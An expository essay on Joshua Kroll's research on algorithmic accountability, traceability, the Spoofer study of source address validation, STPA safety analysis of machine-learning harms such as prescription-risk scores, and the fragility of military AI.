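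Some developers train a model on whatever data they have, without working out what it has learned. Kroll granted that the result is hard to understand, but he called deploying it malpractice. He imagined a credit model that had learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may go with a good income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could dress up to fool the model. A developer who validated the model properly would reject it. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome, but they are still responsible for careless treatment. Kroll accepted that a mistake alone does not prove malpractice, and that hardly anyone had yet worked out what counts as responsible enough behaviour in software, so a court would have few standards to apply.

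Validation also depends on where the data came from, and Kroll warned against reusing data when the assumptions behind their collection no longer hold. The dblp bibliography lists two related papers on data governance. "Data Science Data Governance" appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2018, and a 2019 research agenda with Kohli and Laskowski covered privacy and policy in polystores, systems that let users query several kinds of database together.

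"The Fallacy of Inscrutability" also opposes relying on an individual right to explanation, which some scholars wanted for people subject to automated decisions. Explaining individual decisions does not reveal patterns across them. Every black arrestee in Broward County could have received an accurate explanation of his own score without learning about the difference in error rates. An explanation can also describe a model correctly even when the model is wrong about the world. People tend to trust answers from machines, so a plausible explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. Kroll wanted policy to require operators to record and disclose their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking a system adequate.

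This is a strong case against explanation as the only remedy, but a woman who cannot get a loan because of an error in her credit file needs to know which entry to dispute. Kroll cites US credit laws and European data protection law, which give people rights to review or correct such information. A year later, *This Thing Called Fairness* lists access to a decision's data and logic among the requirements of a fair process.

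### Does complexity cause opacity?

Jenna Burrell, a Berkeley professor, argued in 2016 that machine learning can be opaque because it is complex, not only because companies keep secrets. Kroll answered in a footnote that complexity is also a choice, and that aviation systems are complex but still come with robust guarantees of safety. Burrell and Mulligan co-directed the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Working Group (AFOG). Google sponsored the group, and Kroll credits it as a source of his ideas. Scholars discussed his paper in 2018 with Jonathan Mayer as commentator, according to the Privacy Law Scholars Conference's *Historical Dates and Conference Hosts*.

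The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, because engineers build an aircraft from parts they have specified and tested separately, while the parts of a neural network get their roles from training. Kroll is right that using such a network is a choice, since a company can decline to use it. But once the company uses it, the network's complexity can keep anyone from knowing why it gave a certain answer, and publishing everything about it might not help. Kroll wavers on this point. He writes in the abstract that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, but admits in the text that learning technologies are generally hard to understand at that level.

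"Built for a purpose" is also an awkward description of the general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026. Developers train these models to handle almost any request and discover some of their abilities only by testing the finished product. They have no complete list of intended uses to check such a model against. Their design records may show how they trained it but not why it gave a particular piece of medical advice.

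The premise works better for the organisations that use these models. A hospital that has a model summarise patients' notes has a definite purpose, can compare the summaries with the notes, and can answer for its decision to rely on them. But the hospital did not choose the training data, and the developer may never have judged the model fit for that ward. If a summary leaves out an allergy, each can blame the other. Kroll's argument about power applies here, since the developer decides how much the hospital gets to see. His malpractice standard would still forbid the hospital to use the model untested, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

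### False return addresses

Kroll acknowledged that evidence does not make anyone act on it, and he joined a network security study that measured this problem. Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, which the sender can falsify. Attackers use these spoofed packets to flood websites with traffic that is hard to trace. A network can help prevent this by checking that packets leaving it carry legitimate addresses, a practice called source address validation that had been recommended for nearly 20 years. However, the check mainly protects other networks, while the network that installs it pays the cost.

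In November 2019, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, reported how widely networks had adopted source address validation, which filters out packets with false source addresses. Kroll was the fifth of six authors. Volunteers installed a program called Spoofer, which sends such packets to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, no network on the way has filtered them out. An automatic version, released in May 2016, raised the average from 174 test sessions a month to 10,639. By August 2019 the tests had reached 6,938 autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the internet, about a tenth of the total. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, still count Spoofer among the established tools.

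In the final year of data, at least a quarter of the tested systems let spoofed packets out, and filtering had not measurably increased in a decade. At least two thirds also failed to block incoming packets that falsely claimed to come from inside the same network. Blocking those packets protects the network that does it, so bad incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Operators also lacked time and knowledge, according to a 2017 survey of 84 operators. The volunteers who ran the tests were not a random sample and tested some countries far more than others, but the researchers found that earlier results accurately predicted later ones.

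Between 2016 and 2018 they also sent 1,877 private warnings to networks that had failed the test. When they stopped, the rate of fixes for outgoing packets did not drop. Public monthly reports to network operators' mailing lists seemed to work better. After these began in April 2018, fixes rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. In Brazil, 21 percent of failing systems fixed the problem in the year before the reports and 31 percent in the year after. In the United States, the share rose from 16 to 24 percent. These comparisons have no control group, and Brazil also had a training programme for operators. Overall, the project found signs of a fix in 352 blocks of 256 addresses and none in 4,480 others.

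Public promises to filter spoofed traffic had little effect. Among networks that had joined an industry initiative and made this promise, 11 percent allowed spoofing in tests they had probably run on themselves. In tests that visitors had more likely run, 25 percent did, about the same as networks in general. The National Science Foundation had encouraged applicants for campus network grants to deal with spoofing and run the test, but only four of the 22 winners in 2014 and 2016 ran it during the application period.

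Luckie and colleagues therefore considered law and government purchasing. Liability would give networks a reason to filter, but victims can seldom trace an attack, and under US law networks are generally presumed not to be responsible for traffic that only passes through them. Federal disclosure rules might already cover filtering, though enforcement was weak. The government could also make filtering a condition of its internet contracts. The researchers had heard that one federal purchasing standard included filtering until cloud providers objected that it was "too hard to implement". They concluded that the only likely way to get the remaining networks to filter was for equipment makers to turn the filter on by default.

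## The Naval Postgraduate School: traceability, safety engineering and military AI, since 2019

The Naval Postgraduate School awards master's degrees and doctorates, and many of its students are serving officers. A conference panel in the NPS Foundation's *AI Enabled Warfighters Accelerating Talent and Technology for Decisive Advantage* (2025) included a Marine captain studying for a master's degree at the school and an Army lieutenant colonel on its faculty. According to the school's *Department of Computer Science* catalogue page, Kroll joined in 2019 and is still an assistant professor. The school's *Computer Science Research* page lists the Defense Department and the National Security Agency among the department's partners. Kroll's 2014 protocols would have limited the agency's access to phone records. The page also lists papers by colleagues from 2025 but nothing by Kroll dated after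 2024.

In 2024, Kroll and Christopher Landis, a Navy commander and doctoral student, published a paper that applies the NIST Privacy Framework to inference risks. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that handle personal data. Inference risks arise when someone can work out a sensitive fact from data that do not state it. For example, regular trips to a clinic may suggest an illness. According to dblp, in 2021 Kroll had already published lessons from applying the framework, with Thomas Carter and James Bret Michael as co-authors.

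### Traceability

"The Fallacy of Inscrutability" urged investigators to look for the reasons behind a system. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll turned to the records they would need. He defines traceability as requiring records that show how a system worked, how people made it and for what purpose. Procedural regularity requires less, because an agency can prove it applied a rule consistently without explaining why the rule was chosen.

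The word "traceable" came from policy, as one of five ethical principles for military AI that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, set out in its 2019 *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The Defense Department's own wording, as given in Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI* (2021), asks that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, which engineers cannot program, and that data sources be auditable, which engineers can support by recording where the data came from.

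Kroll compared such statements from around the world, worked out what they would require of software, and matched those requirements to existing tools and procedures. He found that practitioners lacked some of what traceability requires.

Suppose a navy uses a model to predict which ship engines will fail, and an engine it rated sound breaks down at sea. Investigators would need several kinds of record:

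| Question | Record that helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | A log of the input, the model version and the prediction | Why anyone relied on that model |
| Would it do the same again? | The saved data, code, settings and random seed | Whether the prediction was reasonable |
| Why did people build it this way? | Design records, with the purpose, the rejected options and the test results | Whether their reasons were good |

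Software can write the log automatically, but people have to write the design records, preferably while they still remember the reasons for their decisions. Military systems also face adversaries, and *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of US recommendations, warns that an attacker could use audit tools to learn how an algorithm works.

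*FUTURE-AI* (2021) recounts that the European Commission's expert group had classed traceability as part of transparency, along with explainability and openness about a system's limits. Kroll instead treats transparency as a means of holding people to account, and uses traceability to decide when disclosure would help do that.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) proposed a similar duty to keep records, which they called reviewability. They started from English administrative law, under which judges reviewing an official's decision consider the process around it as well as the result. The records would cover a system's commissioning, training, testing and individual decisions, as well as the effects of those decisions and any later investigation.

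Cobbe and her co-authors paid particular attention to who would read the records. A regulator, a court and a member of the public need different information, and too much of it can hide what matters. They also described "unwitting opacity", which arises when people fail to record something because they don't realize anyone will need it.

An organisation could adopt both proposals. Kroll's is more useful to an engineer who has to turn a principle into software, while reviewability helps a lawyer decide what a court will want to see. If a council's software wrongly stopped a family's housing benefit, an investigation under either proposal would look for the cause in the data, the design and the decision to use the system. Reviewability also explicitly covers what happened to the family afterwards and how the council investigated.

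Both also place less weight on explanations of individual decisions. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) further cautioned that people may blame an algorithm that appears to give reasons for its decisions, letting its developers escape responsibility.

Kroll returned to the subject in 2023 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. He co-wrote the report on its seminar "Accountable Software Systems" with four others, including the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac and the law scholar Michael Veale.

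### Traceability in 2026

Traceability is now part of AI regulation. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for records that support oversight, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). *From Principles to Practice* (2024), a review of AI rules, cites Kroll's paper on why regulators need traceability.

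One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) called missing traceability a "significant issue" because colleagues were copying AI-generated text into their work without recording where it came from. Concern about traceability was strongest in regulated industries and the public sector.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes what a full history of a model would contain: the data and earlier models used to build it, how it was trained, and the safety thresholds that decided which version reached customers. Model cards, which are short descriptions of single models, do not link this information together. The paper proposes signed statements about a model's origins that a computer can check and that keep trade secrets private. The cryptography in "Accountable Algorithms" had a similar aim.

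Researchers also know little about where records fail in working products. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found plenty of writing on what ought to be traceable, but no study that showed where traceability fails in a very large platform's recommendation system.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) argues that even a complete record of a decision does not settle whether it was justified. For example, a log may show that a manager released a model an hour after it failed a test. Kroll's definition helps by requiring the manager's reasons too, but somebody with authority still has to decide whether those reasons were good enough.

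### Working back from harm

Records help after something has gone wrong. Kroll's next project borrowed from system safety engineering, which treats accidents as failures to control a whole system of people and machines. Such failures can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software interpreted the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines.

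System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems in advance. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and engineers have used it on nuclear plants and spacecraft. Kroll tested it on social harms with Logan Mailloux, Edgar Jatho, a Navy commander whose doctorate he supervised, and others. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) presents one case study, and *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account.

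Their main example is a score that doctors and pharmacists use to judge how likely a patient is to misuse prescription drugs. By the team's count, 27 of 51 US jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used machine learning for such scores. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses required their pharmacists to consult one.

STPA starts with losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected cannot accept. The team listed more than thirty and merged them into five groups: death or injury, unequal treatment, social and economic damage, worse healthcare, and pressure on patients to turn to crime or unsafe treatment. It then listed hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. A patient with an inappropriately high score is in a hazardous state, even if no harm has happened yet.

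The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of who controls what. Each controller takes actions and gets feedback. A doctor, for example, prescribes a drug and sees how the patient responds. The developers have their own loop, in which they choose the model's data and goal.

The analysts then take each control action and ask how it could become unsafe. They consider what happens if someone omits it, performs it, gets the timing wrong, or does too much or too little. For the risk score, they found these possibilities:

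| Control action | Hazards it could cause |
|---|---|
| The system gives no score, which then defaults to zero | A doctor over-prescribes to a patient susceptible to addiction |
| The system gives a score | Doctors abandon the patient, or the patient misses the best treatment or gives up on medical care |
| The score is too low | A doctor over-prescribes, and the system misses people at risk |
| The score is too high | A doctor under-prescribes or abandons the patient, and false alarms become excessive |

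Timing did not apply to the score. The second row is the least obvious, because giving a score can be hazardous in itself. The system also evaluates the scores of all a doctor's patients together, which may make the doctor reluctant to treat anyone who would raise the total.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which trace the path from cause to harm. For example, a doctor worried about that total might stop prescribing to a patient in severe pain, who then buys pills from a dealer and dies of an overdose. The analysts can then require that the system prevent doctors from abandoning patients in this way, without specifying whether to redesign the score, monitor patients who lose their prescriptions or train doctors. Anyone who later questions the requirement can trace it back through the unsafe action and the hazard to the loss.

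The scenario is plausible partly because the scores make many mistakes. Jatho and colleagues cite research by Angela Kilby, who rebuilt similar models. Only 11 percent of the patients with the top 1 percent of scores were true positives, and these made up 37 percent of all the patients the score was meant to find. At those rates, in a population of 100,000, the system would flag 1,000 people, 890 of them wrongly, and miss about 190 of the roughly 300 who needed help.

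States wanted fewer addictions and overdose deaths, but the team concluded that the score's goal was to reduce diversion, the illegal sale or misuse of prescription drugs. The team pointed out that diversion and opioid prescribing had fallen as states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths had risen.

Those trends cannot show that the scores caused deaths, since illegally made fentanyl was spreading in the same years. The team also had no access to a real scoring system and relied on manuals, laws and published research. State manuals described key variables as predictive of accidental overdose death, so the score may have been closer to the public goal than the team acknowledged.

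The team acknowledged that other researchers had already found the mismatch. It said STPA raised the problem in the first steps, whereas the earlier discovery took substantial research. But the analysts already had that research, so the case does not show that they would have noticed the mismatch without it.

A second case study, on police facial recognition, listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the police arrest an innocent man because he resembles a photograph and a witness wrongly confirms the match. Even a system that was 99.9 percent accurate would misidentify about 5,400 people if the police used it on all 5.4 million adults in New York City.

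### Time and expertise

Kroll and Jatho also worked with Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at Google and McGill University, to find out what people in industry thought of such methods. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners about how they managed social and ethical risks, then asked for their first reactions to STPA and to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method for examining how each part or step could fail.

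The researchers found existing risk management disjointed and inconsistent. They concluded that the two methods could give it a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Practitioners could see a use for STPA, but the interviews don't show that it would make their products safer, because nobody had yet tried it on a product and compared the results.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a follow-up that Rismani led, applied both methods to professional artists' use of an image generator. The researchers offered this partial analysis as an illustration of how the methods could transfer.

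One objection to STPA is that it is slow and needs experts. The prescription team had seven members, including an STPA specialist and a sociologist, and the others studied a textbook, a handbook and training videos. Jatho and colleagues reported spending considerable time finding the right level of detail. They also conceded that the results depend much more on the analysts' expertise than in a conventional safety analysis. A small company releasing a new version every week would struggle to do an analysis like this.

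In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for keeping an advanced AI agent under control. He suggested that, because the method is so systematic, language models could do more of the work and reduce the burden on experts. They could well speed up filling in the tables of unsafe actions, where an analyst asks the same questions about each action. They would help less with choosing the losses, because somebody has to decide that an untreated patient's pain counts as one. The sociologist's contribution to the prescription study suggests that a team of engineers may overlook such losses.

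### "Too Fragile to Fight?"

Jatho and Kroll brought these concerns to a naval audience in "Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?", which won the US Naval Institute's 2021 Information Warfare Essay Contest and appeared in the February 2022 issue of the institute's magazine, *Proceedings*. They warned the armed forces against relying too heavily on AI, whose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. According to Tonthat (2022), in *NPS Student, Professor Win 2021 USNI Information Warfare Essay Contest*, Jatho had the idea in 2020 while taking Kroll's course on trustworthy and responsible AI. He said that AI can seem to do a great job until it reaches the battlefield, where it proves "extraordinarily brittle and easy to break". Brookings, a Washington think tank, also lists Kroll as a guest author.

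Kroll developed the technical case with Valdis Berzins, a colleague at the school, in a report for naval aviation, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022). The report starts from the way engineers normally check software, against a written specification. They can write one for a program that lowers an aircraft's landing gear, but nobody can write down what a hostile ship looks like in every light and sea. Developers instead train a model on pictures, which take the place of the specification. Testing the model on similar pictures then reveals little about how it will perform in conditions that the collection left out.

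Kroll and Berzins also doubted that a human supervisor would make up for this. People come to depend on automation, lose skills they no longer practise, tire of alarms and misunderstand what mode a machine is in. Kroll and Berzins considered these problems manageable, but only if designers plan for them. They described the assurance cases of the time (the arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough to use) as ad hoc.

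Kroll and Berzins also argue for caution on military grounds. A US commission had called AI adoption a national imperative for staying competitive, and they replied that adopting fragile AI could erode the country's advantage. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related argument that talk of an AI arms race with China has become an excuse for dropping safety thresholds that date from the Cold War.

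The essay's evidence predates ChatGPT, and AI systems have become far more capable since, so that evidence cannot show how often a 2026 system would fail. But the underlying problem remains. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that traditional learning methods assume stable conditions and break down when the environment changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". Training one model to withstand every change can make it so conservative that it performs poorly. The National Academies also called for changes in how engineers specify, verify and validate systems that learn.

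Evidence from combat is scarcer. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that on July 6, 2026, Russian drones that chose their own course to a target attacked Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and someone had identified canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

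The strike fits the STPA view of accidents. The operators could not control the drones in flight, so nobody could correct the navigation error, and the decision to attack canisters beside a petrol station had put civilians at risk before any drone went off course. One strike is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and because the error was in navigation, it does not show that the drone mistook a person for a canister.

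Even when people remain in charge, they may not have time to check the targets. At a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than humans can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Recording each approval would not solve this, because an officer can approve a target in seconds without examining it. An STPA analyst would treat a hurried approval as an unsafe control action, and could require the system to wait until the officer has had time to examine the evidence.
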